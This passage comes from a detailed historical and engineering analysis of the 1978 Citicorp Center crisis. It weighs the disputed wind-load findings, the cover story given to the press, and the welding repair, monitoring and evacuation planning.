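The Ontario results partly address this concern. That model had the sloping roof and included the buildings within 2,000 feet. According to Duthinh, LeMessurier said in his 1995 MIT lecture that those tests had shown higher overturning moments in face winds. The real tower therefore seems to have followed the same pattern, at least for the overall tipping force. The tests don't directly show how the forces in individual braces compared.

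A more serious gap is that Park and colleagues didn't test the bolted joints. They lacked a complete set of blueprints, so they chose the sizes of the steel members themselves and adjusted them until the frame was strong enough by modern standards. The table therefore shows the spare capacity of their design, not of the real tower. They also checked only one combination of loads, in which they raised the building's dead load by a fifth. The extra weight makes a brace more likely to buckle under compression, but it also presses the joints together, so this was a lenient test of whether they would pull apart.

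Their comparison between wind directions probably does apply to the joints. In the earlier example, LeMessurier's 40 per cent increase in tension raised the force on the joint from 25 units to 65. If a quartering wind lowered the tension by a quarter, from 100 units to 75, gravity would offset all of it and the joint would carry no tension. A seemingly moderate disagreement about the wind is therefore enough to change the result from a dangerous joint to one under no strain.

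But the joints also had to survive head-on winds. Duthinh's conclusion holds only "if the building had been safely designed for head-on winds", and there is good reason to doubt that it was. In Penn State's simplified example, classifying the braces as trusses halved the number of bolts even for a head-on wind. Holland reports that each joint had only four bolts and that LeMessurier thought it should have had 14, but he doesn't say how many of the missing ten were for quartering winds.

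NIST's figures suggest another possible weakness. A face wind pushes the tower back and also rocks it sideways, so the braces resist forces in two directions at once. The combined overturning moment peaked at 6.58. According to Duthinh, the sideways part was then at its own peak of 6.01, which leaves about 2.7 along the wind. A brace that resists both carries a load roughly proportional to their sum, 8.7, which is about 45 per cent more than the sideways peak alone would produce. The same arithmetic gives about 6.1 for a quartering wind, consistent with NIST's finding that face winds are worse.

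Duthinh says the original engineers designed for wind along each of the building's axes. If they never combined the two, they could have underestimated the force on the joints in a face wind by about the same proportion as LeMessurier feared in a quartering wind. This is rough arithmetic, and only an analysis of the real joints could confirm it. But the tower may have needed the welding even if LeMessurier was wrong about the wind direction. Duthinh calls the supposed doubling of brace forces the "major (but not the only)" reason for the repair.

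### The engineers who thought the danger was real

Davenport and Robertson both examined the problem in 1978, and neither is known to have thought LeMessurier was exaggerating. Davenport's advice about vibration had made the danger look greater. Robertson at first said only that the problem was very serious if LeMessurier's account was correct. He then insisted on re-evaluating the whole tower, including how sensitive the chevron braces were to quartering winds.

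Robertson's office later suggested in a letter that things had been worse than LeMessurier admitted. Kremer cites a report on the letter in the trade magazine *Engineering News-Record* of 30 October 1995 but doesn't say what the further problems were, so the letter is weak evidence about the wind or the bolts. It does suggest that Robertson, the second engineer on the repair, still considered the danger real 17 years later. He had no obvious reason to protect LeMessurier, although a graver danger would also have made his own part in the repair more important.

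Davenport and Robertson had access to the real building and the original wind data, while the NIST team had a better method but had to apply it to a substitute. Neither side's evidence is strong enough to justify dismissing the other's.

The *Journal of Structural Engineering* invited formal discussion of the NIST paper until August 2019, but there seems to be no published technical reply from the Ontario laboratory, Robertson's firm or LeMessurier's. DeCarolis, the former architecture student, responded to the NIST work in *Citicorp Building* and accepted that the repairs may have been unnecessary, but he didn't test the findings. The ASCE review repeated the 1978 odds as fact in 2025 and didn't mention the NIST findings, even though the society's own journal had published them.

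### Whether it was reasonable to act

Repairing the tower could have been the right decision even if LeMessurier was wrong about the risk. In August 1978, his calculation showed that the tower might fall, he had data from a leading authority on wind, and the height of the hurricane season was only a few weeks away.

The repair was also cheap compared with a collapse. LeMessurier first told the bank it would cost $1 million, and later estimates ranged from $4.3 million to $8 million. At a risk of 1 in 55 a year, the expected loss on the $175 million building alone was about $3.2 million a year, so even an $8 million repair would have paid for itself in under three years. If LeMessurier had overestimated the risk tenfold, recovering the cost would have taken about 25 years. The repair was worth doing in either case, because a collapse might also have killed thousands of people.

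The NIST post argues that the overturning moments measured in the 1970s should have shown the designers that face winds governed the design, so a critic could say the mistake was avoidable. Those measurements were a good reason to check the calculation again, but not to delay the welding, because they don't settle how much force reaches each joint. The engineers could have started the repair and checked the estimate at the same time.

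### How secrecy affected the checking

Robertson's re-evaluation was a real second look, but the welders were already at work while he did it. Morgenstern doesn't mention anyone repeating LeMessurier's calculation of the return periods. Few people in the group had much reason to argue that he had exaggerated the danger, and anyone who wrongly did so might have shared the blame for thousands of deaths. The insurer, which eventually agreed to pay $2 million, had the clearest financial reason to question the repair, but its lawyers relied on Robertson, who took a more cautious view than LeMessurier.

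Engineers outside the group couldn't question the estimate because they didn't know about it. According to Kremer, LeMessurier discussed Citicorp at length in a paper on his forty years of wind engineering, which he presented at an engineering conference in Boston in April 1995, but he left out the crisis. *The New Yorker* published the story less than two months later. The original wind-tunnel report remained private even after that, so the NIST team, whose paper appeared 41 years after the repair, had to use data from Tokyo.

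Even if the danger had been made public in 1978, nobody could have done the same analysis, because the computers of the time weren't powerful enough. But another wind engineer with the laboratory's results could have raised Duthinh's main objection, that two gusting winds don't peak together, that autumn without a modern computer. That engineer could have worked in confidence, as Davenport and Robertson did, so the bank could have had the estimate independently checked without telling the public.

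The missing check mattered beyond Citicorp, because other engineers might have been making the same mistake if LeMessurier was right about quartering winds, and have been learning a false technical lesson since 1995 if he was wrong. Kremer also reports that LeMessurier told an MIT audience that another fifty-storey building was "totally under-designed" and likely to collapse. He wouldn't identify it, so nobody in the audience could check that claim either.

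## Who was told, and what the public heard

Between 26 July and 8 August 1978, LeMessurier's discovery reached a wind laboratory, an insurer, an architect, a bank, the Red Cross and the city government, in that order. Most of those told could help with the repair or might have to pay for it. People who worked in the tower or lived near it heard only that engineers wanted some extra welding and that there was no danger. Newspapers reported the welding on 9 August, but the bank, the engineers and the city hid the reason for it, which didn't come out for nearly 17 years.

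### The laboratory, the lawyers and the insurer

On 26 July LeMessurier showed his new calculations to Davenport and Davenport's deputy and asked them not to go easy on him. Morgenstern writes that only LeMessurier and Davenport then knew the full implications. Davenport had no authority over a building in New York. He could have gone to the owner or the city, but his laboratory's clients probably expected it to keep their test results private. If he had kept quiet and the tower had fallen, people would have asked what he had known.

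In Maine two days later, LeMessurier considered saying nothing. Kremer quotes his later remark that his Canadian friends were so professional that "they would keep their traps shut forever". This prediction was never tested, because LeMessurier decided to speak. If he was right, the warning depended almost entirely on him. He remembered thinking that he had information nobody else in the world had, which was a slight exaggeration, since he had also talked to a trusted associate in Cambridge and told his wife that there was a problem.

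On Monday 31 July LeMessurier tried to reach Stubbins, who was in California. He had lunch instead with Carl Sapers, a friend who was also Stubbins's lawyer, and outlined the emergency. Stubbins's firm held the main contract with the bank, so it was exposed to any claim the bank might bring. Sapers advised LeMessurier to consult his own insurer before telling Citicorp.

LeMessurier called the Northbrook Insurance Company, which referred him to its lawyers in New York and warned him not to discuss the matter with anyone else. This was probably an ordinary precaution for an insurer, because an admission of fault makes a claim harder to defend, and Northbrook also insured the New York partner firm. But LeMessurier needed the bank's permission to weld the joints. If he had followed the instruction for long, he would have lost some of the few weeks left before the height of the hurricane season.

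At nine on Tuesday morning, LeMessurier met a group of lawyers who, he said, "wanted to meet me to find out if I was nutty". He told them the whole story, including the 16-year estimate. They sent for a second engineer rather than stalling by disputing his figures or demanding a longer investigation. Everyone at the meeting agreed that LeMessurier and Stubbins should tell Citicorp as soon as possible.

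Once its lawyers believed LeMessurier, the insurer also had a financial reason to support the repair. He thought the repair would cost about a million dollars, while a collapse could have brought claims far larger than any engineer's policy would cover. The precaution also caused little delay, because Stubbins was the only one of the two designers who had ever dealt directly with Wriston, and he didn't get home until Tuesday evening.

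Accounts differ on who hired Robertson, the second engineer. Kremer describes him as a consultant to Citicorp, and some retellings say the bank's lawyers hired him. Robertson remembered a call "out of the blue" from a lawyer who wouldn't tell him what the meeting was about. He refused to come, but a few minutes later another lawyer told him there was a problem with Citicorp Center, and he went that morning. Nobody at Citicorp knew of the problem until the next day, so the insurer's lawyers must have called him in. Within days he was advising the bank directly and meeting Wriston at night, so Kremer's description fits his later role.

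Robertson had no part in the original mistake and no contract to protect, but his reputation was at stake because he would share responsibility for whatever the group did next. He also had contacts that LeMessurier needed, including the steel contractor that had put up the World Trade Center.

### The architect and the bank

LeMessurier went to Stubbins's house on Tuesday evening and told him, more than a day after Stubbins's lawyer had heard. "He winced, I must admit," LeMessurier recalled. Stubbins could lose his reputation along with his best-known building, and the bank could sue his firm first. He agreed to fly to New York the next morning.

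On 2 August LeMessurier and Stubbins could not get past the secretaries of Wriston or the bank's president, William Spencer. Stubbins then got an appointment with Reed. In half an hour LeMessurier described the defect, his plan for the repair and its likely cost, and asked for immediate help. Reed thanked them without committing himself. A couple of hours later he came to LeMessurier's office with Wriston, who promised the bank's support.

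The bank could pay for the repair and let welders into the offices. It could also have warned its tenants or moved its own staff out. It stood to lose a $175 million headquarters less than a year old, the rent from its tenants and some of its reputation for soundness. By LeMessurier's account, Wriston began by saying, "I guess my job is to handle the public relations of this," and asked for something to write on. Morgenstern doesn't report any discussion at the bank that day about whether to tell the tenants.

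From 3 August, more people became involved as the repair required them. The first were Henry DeFord and Robert Dexter, the two vice-presidents who managed the work for the bank, and then engineers from the steel contractor. The damper's manufacturer, an instrument company and several weather experts followed. These people must have known that the bank was worried about wind, but it isn't clear how much more each of them knew.

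### The Red Cross and the city

On the evening of 7 August DeFord, Dexter and Robertson met Mike Reilly, the Red Cross's director of disaster services for the New York area. "They laid out the dilemma, and it was clearly an ominous event," Reilly told Morgenstern. The Red Cross was the first organisation told whose job was to keep people nearby safe, and it heard 12 days after Davenport did. It had neither designed nor insured the tower, so it had less to lose than anyone told earlier. It could shelter and feed people, but it couldn't order anyone to leave a building or make the bank repair one. The police and the mayor's emergency office joined later meetings to plan an evacuation.

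The city's Department of Buildings had to be told because the work needed its approval. On the afternoon of 8 August, LeMessurier spent more than an hour in Robertson's office telling the acting building commissioner and nine other senior officials about diagonal winds, the planned repairs and his own office's failure to see the danger. Arthur Nusbaum, the construction company's project manager, was impressed by his frankness and asked, "If you're gonna kill a guy like LeMessurier, why should anybody ever talk?"

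These officials were the only people in the group who could refuse a permit, impose conditions on it or order people out of the building. They asked a few technical questions, praised LeMessurier's candour and asked him to keep them informed. They also solved a shortage of qualified welders by letting a trusted inspector test and certify new ones on the spot. Morgenstern thinks this was all they could reasonably do given the urgency. That is true of the repair, but they could also have asked the bank to correct what it had told the public that morning.

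A public scare could have hurt the city's economy. Kremer recalls that New York lost 600,000 jobs in the 1970s, that dozens of large companies left and that the city nearly ran out of money in 1975. Citicorp had advertised the tower as proof of its loyalty to the city, with the line "We're staying here." There is no evidence that any official considered this on 8 August, but any who did would have had another reason to prefer a quiet repair.

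Kremer and the AIA Trust name the acting commissioner as Blaise Parascandola, while some other accounts name Irving Minkin. According to Kremer, the *Daily News* quoted Parascandola as acting commissioner on 9 August 1978, the day after the meeting, and that is better evidence than a later retelling. Some accounts also say that Mayor Ed Koch knew, but Morgenstern mentions only the mayor's emergency office.

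The bank probably told the public that there was no danger a few hours before LeMessurier told the city's building officials about the problem. Morgenstern and the AIA Trust, who give the more detailed chronology, put the press release first, on the same day. The Online Ethics Center calls informing the press the "final task", and Karagianis also places it after the talks with officials. If the press release did come first, then by the time the officials learned of the danger, they had to either contradict one of the city's largest companies or go along with it.

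### Everyone else

The tenants and the bank's ordinary employees heard nothing of the danger. The evacuation planners drew up a zone that Kremer puts at 156 city blocks. The residents, shop workers and property owners inside it would have learned of the plan only if a hurricane approached. Marani notes that the congregation of St Peter's, whose church the tower overhung, took no part in the talks about the repair or a possible disaster.

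Tenants could see the carpenters and plywood enclosures in their offices, so the bank needed to give them an explanation. According to Morgenstern, LeMessurier suggested one that would serve for both the press and the tenants. Unlike most New Yorkers, the tenants had a direct reason to ask whether their offices were safe, and the answer available to them was misleading.

Engineers outside the group were not told either, and they went on admiring the tower's design. Diane Hartley, who had first asked about diagonal winds, learned of the emergency from a television programme in the 1990s. She told the podcast 99% Invisible that she nearly dropped the baby she was holding. At first she assumed that some other student had been a better researcher than she was.

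### A true detail becomes a cover story

The explanation for the press and the tenants came from LeMessurier's visit to Ontario. One of Davenport's assistants mentioned that, statistically, the likely wind speeds might be slightly higher than the laboratory had predicted in 1973. LeMessurier at first saw this as further damage to his career, but later passed it to Citicorp as the possible basis of a cover story.

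The cover story was useful because it was true, came from a respected laboratory whose data no reporter could inspect, and explained why a new building needed work without anyone having made a mistake. If the wind statistics had changed since the design, the engineers had been right in 1973 and the bank was keeping the building up to date.

The laboratory's advice about vibration in diagonal winds had alarmed LeMessurier in Ontario. The cover story cited the same laboratory but wrongly gave slightly higher wind speeds as the reason the joints needed steel plates.

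The Online Ethics Center says that the new wind data suggested higher winds "for that year", which would make it a forecast for 1978, but the assistant was talking about a revision to long-term statistics. Accounts disagree on where the bank first cited the data. Karagianis and the Online Ethics Center say the bank cited it in the press release, while Morgenstern, who quotes from the release, says it came up in DeFord's interviews. Morgenstern's version is more reliable because he seems to have seen the release itself, though he doesn't print all three of its paragraphs.

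### The public statements

This section distinguishes three ways of keeping the danger from the public. Silence means leaving a question unanswered. A partial truth is accurate but leads the listener to a wrong conclusion. A falsehood contradicts what the speaker had good reason to believe. A statement made in 1978 can therefore be a falsehood even if the NIST engineers are right that diagonal winds were never the main threat, because nobody in the group knew that at the time.

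| Source | Public statement | What the insiders believed | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release, 8 August | Engineers had recommended extra welding in the wind bracing | They had recommended it because joints might fail | Partial truth |
| Press release, 8 August | Engineers had given assurances that there was no danger | The bank was planning for an evacuation on an engineer's advice | Falsehood |
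| DeFord, to reporters | The bank acted as soon as it learned of new data from wind tests | It acted because LeMessurier thought the tower could fall | Partial truth |
| DeFord, *Daily News* | The tower could already withstand a hundred-year wind | A 16-year storm could bring it down, or a 55-year storm with the damper running | Falsehood |
| Acting commissioner, to reporters | The work was only a prudent response to new weather data | LeMessurier had just explained the real reason | Falsehood |
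| Acting commissioner, *Daily News* | Winds of up to 150 miles per hour could break bolts | Much more common winds could break them | Partial truth |
| LeMessurier, *Engineering News-Record* | The tower had well over the support it needed | His own figures showed the opposite | Falsehood |
| LeMessurier, *Engineering News-Record* | He declined to say whether the work was necessary or optional | He thought it urgent | Silence |

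The press release attributed its assurance of "no danger" to unnamed "engineers who designed the building". The closest basis for it was LeMessurier's view that people could safely stay in the tower in all but the most violent weather, as long as the damper worked. The assurance omitted both conditions. A release that included them would have been accurate, but also alarming.

DeFord must have understood the situation. On 3 August he heard LeMessurier's repair plan, and the next day Robertson told him to prepare for an evacuation. He spent the evening of 7 August with the Red Cross, where Reilly found him so anxious that "we wondered if he was going to make it". In interviews published on 9 August, he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the welders' job was "to anticipate the impossible that might happen", and told the *Daily News* that the bank wore "both belts and suspenders". His frankest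 statement to the press was probably one reported by Kremer: "We don't want people concerned, so we sent out a press release."

His claim about new data is harder to classify because it may be literally true. LeMessurier's July figures did come from the laboratory's wind tests, and the bank did agree to the welds as soon as it heard them. But a reader would have wrongly concluded that the bank had received a minor update and responded with great caution.

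Reporters had noticed the crowd of officials at Robertson's office and flooded his switchboard with calls. The acting commissioner returned those calls after the meeting and gave them the bank's explanation. The *Daily News* quoted him as saying that winds of up to 150 miles per hour "could break bolts". He came closer than anyone to telling the public about the weak joints, but the wind speed he mentioned was far above 113 miles per hour, which Kremer says is the highest ever recorded in Manhattan. His remark also carried more weight than DeFord's, because readers would expect a building commissioner to contradict an owner who was wrong about safety.

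LeMessurier spoke to *Engineering News-Record*, the construction magazine now called ENR, for its issue of 17 August. "I advised the bank and they listened to me," he said, and repeated the line about belts and suspenders. The headline called the work an "afterthought". The interview mattered more for his profession than the newspaper stories did, because the magazine's readers included the people most able to question his answer. A truthful account might also have led some of them to check their own towers.

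In 1995 LeMessurier told the same magazine that he "had to tell a few white lies" in 1978. That November he told an MIT audience, "We had to cook up a line of bull", and defended it as a way to avoid spreading terror. ENR reports that Greenburg's book also covers LeMessurier's part in misleading the magazine. These admissions make it unlikely that reporters misquoted him. According to Kremer, nobody else who knew the truth came forward to correct the statements.

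### What the newspapers printed

Marani's phrase, "(nearly) covert", describes the repair more accurately than the many accounts that call it secret. 99% Invisible says that it all happened in secret, and NSPE says that the work was deliberately kept out of public view. But on 9 August the *Wall Street Journal* reported in a headline that the tower was getting more steel bracing "As Added Precaution", and the *Daily News* put the cost at $1 million, LeMessurier's first estimate. A careful reader could have learned that a ten-month-old skyscraper needed stronger wind bracing, that bolts were involved and that the bank didn't want people to worry.

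The welding was visible too. Flying into New York one Sunday night in August, LeMessurier and his wife saw what Morgenstern calls a pillar of fire on the skyline. "Nobody knows what's going on," LeMessurier remembered telling her, "but we know and we can see it right up there in the sky." Announcing the work in a dull press release was a sensible way to protect the secret, because otherwise someone would have asked why welders were in the building every night.

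### The newspaper strike

On the afternoon of 9 August, a *New York Times* reporter tried repeatedly to reach LeMessurier, who got the message at about five o'clock and telephoned Sapers for advice. Sapers saw no real choice and told him to talk to the paper and do the best he could. When LeMessurier rang the *Times* at 6:02 p.m., he heard a recording, because a strike had just closed it and the city's other major papers.

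He later called the strike "the greatest thing that ever happened", and 99% Invisible treats it as the reason word never got out. It did stop the *Times* reporter's enquiry. Because of it, no major city newspaper was publishing on 1 September, when Hurricane Ella was heading north and an emergency group met in Robertson's office at 6:30 a.m. Reporters looking into storm preparations that day might well have found the evacuation plan.

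But the strike began too late to stop the first stories, and it didn't close radio and television stations or papers in other cities. *Engineering News-Record* published its article during the strike. In it, LeMessurier answered a reporter's direct question by saying the tower had more than enough support, which suggests he would have told the *Times* the same. A good reporter might have pressed him harder or found another source among the city officials, but there is little reason to think LeMessurier would have admitted the danger by telephone.

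Accounts differ on how long the newspaper strike lasted. LeMessurier said it lasted until October, and Karagianis says it lasted all summer. Morgenstern writes that the welders finished in October, several weeks before most of the city's papers resumed. October and Morgenstern's later date can both be right if one paper came back before the others. Even by the latest date, the strike covers only about three months of a silence that lasted almost 17 years. None of the papers took the story up again when they returned.

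### Why the secret lasted until 1995

A lawsuit would probably have made the whole story public. On 13 September Citicorp gave notice that it wanted its costs back. According to LeMessurier, the bank put them at $4.3 million. He met DeFord and Dexter without lawyers and offered the $2 million that Northbrook had agreed to pay. They complained that the bank had been "deeply wounded" and tried to bargain, but "they didn't do it with much conviction", he said. After a second meeting, with a Northbrook lawyer present, the bank accepted the money and released Stubbins's firm from any claim. The Online Ethics Center says the bank also agreed to find no fault with LeMessurier's firm.

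By these figures, the bank paid at least $2.3 million, although some accounts say that insurance covered the whole repair. If Nusbaum was right that his company spent $8 million on the structural repairs, the bank paid about $6 million. It may have thought a quiet settlement was worth that much. In a trial, tenants would have learned that they had spent the summer in a building its own engineer thought might fall. Morgenstern mentions no confidentiality clause, and the parties had little need for one.

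Northbrook also benefited from the settlement. The insurer had at first told LeMessurier to speak to nobody. After he told the bank and the danger was averted, he expected Northbrook to raise his premium, but the company lowered it. According to the Online Ethics Center, his secretary persuaded Northbrook's officials that he had prevented one of the worst insurance disasters of all time.

The bank turned the tower into a condominium and sold the office space to Japanese buyers in about 1987, at what Morgenstern calls a handsome profit. He doesn't say whether the buyers knew about the 1978 repair. The joints had been strengthened by then, so the danger had passed, but a seller is unlikely to have wanted to publicize it.

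Dozens of people knew some or all of the story, including city officials, contractors and Red Cross staff. The engineers and the bank had reputations to protect, and the officials had repeated the bank's explanation, which helps explain their silence. After October 1978, speaking out could no longer save lives at Citicorp. The remaining reason to speak was to teach other engineers, which fell mainly to LeMessurier.

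LeMessurier told Karagianis that he hadn't talked about the repair for years and then began telling his classes at Harvard. The story spread by word of mouth. Morgenstern heard it at a dinner party and telephoned LeMessurier in late 1991, according to Kremer. LeMessurier spent several weeks checking Morgenstern's references and reading samples of his work, then told him everything over a long weekend at the house in Maine. The article was written and fact-checked about two years before *The New Yorker* published it, and Kremer doesn't explain the delay.

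In April 1995, LeMessurier presented a paper titled "Forty Years of Wind Engineering: A Personal Memoir" to the American Society of Civil Engineers. In the introduction he promised to "describe the learning process" through the design problems of real buildings, but he left out the crisis at Citicorp. Caution does not easily explain the omission, because by then he had told his students and given a journalist the full account for publication. He may have felt that the journalist's magazine should have the story first, or he may still have found it easier to confess to strangers than to other engineers. When ENR asked him that October why he had held back so much in 1978, he said, "I wasn't ready yet."

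## The repair, the monitoring and the evacuation plan

Welders spent about two months covering more than 200 bolted joints with steel plates, starting with the most critical. Meanwhile, the people in and around the tower depended on the damper, a set of instruments, weather forecasts and a secret plan to evacuate part of midtown Manhattan. Nobody had to use the plan. It might have worked for a hurricane that forecasters predicted a day ahead, but a sudden storm could have struck before anyone ordered an evacuation.

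### Welding the joints

On 3 August workmen tore open a wall on an unoccupied floor so that the engineers could compare a real joint with the drawings. LeMessurier wanted to weld heavy plates across each joint to carry the force the bolts couldn't, and the engineers agreed that this was feasible. Bethlehem Steel had stopped building skyscraper frames, so Robertson called Karl Koch Erecting, the firm that had put up the World Trade Center. According to Morgenstern, Koch had all the steel plate in stock. The final drawings went out on 7 August, five days after the bank first heard of the danger.

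Morgenstern describes the plates as two inches thick, and Kremer adds that they were six feet long. Penn State gives a typical thickness of an inch and a half and a weight of 200 to 300 pounds, and says that each plate was shaped like a long, thick H. A solid plate of Kremer's dimensions, one foot wide, would weigh about 490 pounds. The plates probably varied from joint to joint.

Citicorp wanted the repair to go on around the clock, but Nusbaum, the construction company's project manager, refused to allow welding during office hours because he feared the smoke would panic the tenants and set off every smoke detector. Carpenters and drywall crews came at 5 p.m. to open the walls and put up plywood enclosures around the braces. Welders worked from 8 p.m. until 4 a.m., and labourers then cleaned up before the first secretaries arrived. The work went on seven days a week.

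The building's fire alarms were off during the welding, when a fire was most likely. Keeping the offices open also limited the welders to eight hours a day. If the bank had moved everyone out, welding could in principle have continued around the clock, although a shortage of welders or inspectors might have limited the hours. The lost hours mattered because most of that season's risk fell in August, before the critical joints were strong.

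### Which joint to weld next

LeMessurier set the order of work himself. "I was constantly calculating which joint to fix next," he told Morgenstern. He drew charts showing how much each repair would lengthen the return period of a storm that could cause trouble.

The method follows from his belief that the tower would fall if any one joint broke, and so was only as safe as its weakest joint. Suppose the weakest joint would fail in a 16-year storm, two others in a 20-year storm, and the rest only in a 40-year storm or worse. Welding the weakest joint would raise the tower's return period from 16 years to about 20. Welding only one of the next two would then add little, because a 20-year storm would still break the other, but welding both would raise the return period to about 40 years. Crews working up the building floor by floor might have strengthened dozens of joints and left the tower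 almost as weak as before.

Holland writes that the repairs were about half done by 1 September. LeMessurier thought the return period with the damper running had by then risen from 55 years to 200, which would mean the yearly risk had fallen by nearly three-quarters.

His ranking depended on the same wind calculations that the NIST engineers later disputed. If face winds were the greater threat, other joints may have needed repair first. A mistake in the order would have mattered only until October, because the welders eventually strengthened all the joints.

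### Robertson's review of the whole structure

Robertson would not assume that LeMessurier had found the only fault. He had teams of engineers check other parts of the steel frame, the braces that kept the main columns upright, and the floors. The floors were corrugated metal and concrete, and he feared that the trenches cut in them for electrical cables had made them less rigid.

Tests showed that the floors were sound, but Robertson assumed the worst about how accurately the builders had set the columns. He decided that the columns might lean by an amount too small to detect and ordered extra bracing above the fourteenth floor.

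LeMessurier found the review harrowing, since every new doubt reflected on his design. Morgenstern thinks Robertson was right to insist on it, and that settling for less would have compromised his own position. The review also covered more than LeMessurier had an incentive to check, because an engineer who has just confessed to one serious error has good reason to hope there isn't a second.

### The dispute over the damper

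LeMessurier's office arranged emergency generators for the damper within hours of Wriston's visit on 2 August. By the end of that week, Citicorp had hired the damper's manufacturer, MTS Systems of Minneapolis, to look after it full time. MTS flew in a technician that night and later sent the bank a list of supplies that included three buckets, a grease gun and a radio with a weather band.

LeMessurier thought the generators made the damper reliable enough to keep the tower open. Robertson also wanted the damper kept running, but he refused to count on it because nobody had proved its value as a safety device. It had worked flawlessly, but only since earlier that year, and it was the first of its kind in a large building.

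The way the damper worked supports Robertson. According to Penn State, the block normally rested on the floor. When the wind reached about 25 miles per hour, or sensors detected enough sway, pumps forced oil beneath the block and took some minutes to lift it three-quarters of an inch. It could then slide up to three and a half feet either way, out of step with the tower, which took 6.7 seconds to sway back and forth. The damper therefore needed working pumps, sensors and a control computer as well as electricity, and a generator could supply only the electricity. A damper also takes energy out of a building's sway over repeated cycles, so it can do little about a single violent gust.

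The disagreement made a large difference to how safe the tower seemed on 1 September. LeMessurier's 200-year figure depended on the damper running, and Morgenstern gives no figure for the half-repaired tower without it. In July the damper had lengthened the return period about 3.4 times, from 16 years to 55. If it had the same effect on 1 September, the tower without it could withstand only about a 58-year storm. So Robertson could have thought the tower was about as risky on 1 September as LeMessurier had thought it was in July with the damper running.

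### Instruments and forecasts

On Robertson's recommendation, Citicorp hired a California firm to attach strain gauges to the steel. A strain gauge is a strip of tape containing fine zigzag wires, which stretch with the steel and change in electrical resistance. The signals went by telephone line to Robertson's office, eight blocks away. The telephone company wouldn't hurry to install the lines until Wriston called the president of AT&T, a friend. The new lines went in the next morning.

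The readings jumped whenever the MTS technicians exercised the damper. Once, the readings went off the chart and then stopped. LeMessurier said the installers had not hired union electricians, and that someone had gone up in the middle of the night and cut the wires. Whoever did it may well not have known what the wires were for, since the bank had told people in the building that there was no danger.

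The gauges could measure the strain that wind put on particular structural members, but they were a poor way to trigger an evacuation. LeMessurier wrote in his SERENE document, quoted by Holland, that a collapse "would have come suddenly, without warning". By the time a gauge showed dangerous strain, people on the upper floors would have had little chance of getting out.

Any useful warning had to come from weather forecasts. Robertson assembled a group of experts from universities and Brookhaven National Laboratory and hired two independent forecasters, who sent wind predictions four times a day. Penn State says three meteorologists reported three times a day, and 99% Invisible describes three weather services on duty around the clock. The first account, Morgenstern's, is probably the most reliable because he interviewed Robertson.

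### What it cost

Penn State puts the total cost at $12 million by adding $4 million in fees to Nusbaum's figure of $8 million for the structural repairs. The $4 million is close to the bank's whole claim of $4.3 million, which already included management fees, so Penn State may have counted some of the work twice. Citicorp declined to give its own figure. Even $4.3 million is 17 times what the bank had saved by accepting bolts.

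The $2 million settlement was the limit of LeMessurier's insurance cover, according to Penn State. Citicorp signed contracts for the welding, the damper and the gauges in early August, before anyone had decided who would pay. It kept its lawyers in the background until 13 September, when the weather watch ended. If it had started by claiming damages, the insurer might again have told LeMessurier to stop talking, and the repair depended on his calculations every night.

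### The evacuation plan

LeMessurier had dreaded any talk of evacuation, but Robertson, who had worked on teams studying earthquakes, hurricanes and floods, raised it on 4 August. The first meeting with the Red Cross and about half a dozen later sessions with other agencies produced a plan. In a "wind alert", the police and the mayor's Office of Emergency Management would clear the tower and the surrounding neighbourhood, and the Red Cross would provide food and temporary shelter.

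Morgenstern doesn't report what forecast would count as a wind alert or who would declare one. The police and the mayor's staff had the authority to move people, but needed the engineers to tell them when the tower was in danger. LeMessurier had refused to express that danger as a wind speed, but forecasters predict wind speeds and directions. Someone would have had to decide from a forecast, within hours, whether to evacuate. None of the main accounts mentions an agreed rule for making that decision.

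The accounts also disagree about the size of the plan and of the disaster it was meant for.

| Detail | Figure | Given by | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The surrounding neighbourhood | Morgenstern | Interviews with those involved |
| Area | 156 city blocks | Kremer | A 1996 BBC/A&E television documentary |
| Area | Ten-block radius | 99% Invisible | Not stated |
| Red Cross | 1,200 to 2,000 workers | Morgenstern | Planning sessions |
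| Red Cross | 2,000 workers | Penn State | LeMessurier's MIT lecture and Morgenstern |
| Red Cross | 2,500 volunteers | 99% Invisible | Not stated |
| Deaths | Thousands | Holland | LeMessurier's written analysis |
| Deaths | Up to 200,000 | Kremer | A BBC web page citing the Red Cross |

The two precise figures for the area may describe the same zone. If a block means the distance between two numbered streets, about a twentieth of a mile, ten blocks is half a mile. A circle of that radius around the tower would hold very roughly 130 to 160 city blocks. Half a mile is nearly three times the tower's height, so the planners must have considered more than the area the tower could hit directly. 99% Invisible describes buildings falling like dominoes as far as Central Park but cites no engineering study of whether that could happen.

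The Red Cross numbers differ less than they seem to. Morgenstern gives a range for how many workers the organisation would mobilize after an alert, whereas the other two accounts describe people already on standby. Morgenstern's version is more plausible, because keeping 2,000 people ready for weeks would have made secrecy much harder.

The evidence for the figure of 200,000 deaths is very weak. Kremer took it from the BBC page, not from a Red Cross document. The bank later estimated that 25,000 people passed through the complex in a whole day. The death figure is eight times that, so many other crowded buildings would have had to be destroyed too. According to Holland, the Red Cross helped the group think about what a collapse in midtown might look like. It may have produced a similar number then. The figure may also have begun as a count of everyone inside the evacuation zone. LeMessurier's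 estimate of "thousands" is vaguer but much more plausible.

### 1 September

The only real alarm came shortly before dawn on Friday 1 September, when weather services reported Hurricane Ella off Cape Hatteras, North Carolina, and heading for New York. The emergency group met in Robertson's office at 6:30 a.m. LeMessurier recalled that nobody dared say they would probably have to press the panic button, but "everybody was sweating blood".

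As the storm approached, DeFord and Dexter, the bank's two vice-presidents, asked about the repairs. LeMessurier told them that the welders had fixed the most critical joints and gave them the 200-year figure. Morgenstern writes that Ella turned out to sea a few hours later. LeMessurier stayed in Manhattan overnight instead of joining his family in Maine. On Saturday the sky was clear, and he visited the Cloisters.

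The weather record is less dramatic. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Tropical Cyclone Season Summary for 1978* places Ella 925 kilometres (575 miles) southeast of Cape Hatteras on 31 August, when it became a hurricane. It kept moving west-northwest and strengthening, but by 2 September it had slowed to a northward drift. It did not speed away to the northeast until the 3rd. Morgenstern writes that the hurricane moved steadily eastward through Friday night, but it was apparently still lingering offshore on the Saturday LeMessurier spent at the museum.

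Ella had winds of about 125 miles per hour on the Friday, but the National Hurricane Center had forecast the day before that the storm would turn northeast without coming ashore in North Carolina. It never came within several hundred miles of New York, and its strongest gust on the North Carolina coast was about 31 miles per hour.

99% Invisible says that the authorities were hours away from ordering the evacuation. That could be true even though Ella never came close to the tower. Cape Hatteras is nearly 400 miles from New York, so a hurricane travelling from there would arrive in about 20 hours at 20 miles per hour, or ten hours at 40. If the planners needed most of a day to clear the zone, they had to decide on Friday, before they could know whether Ella would turn.

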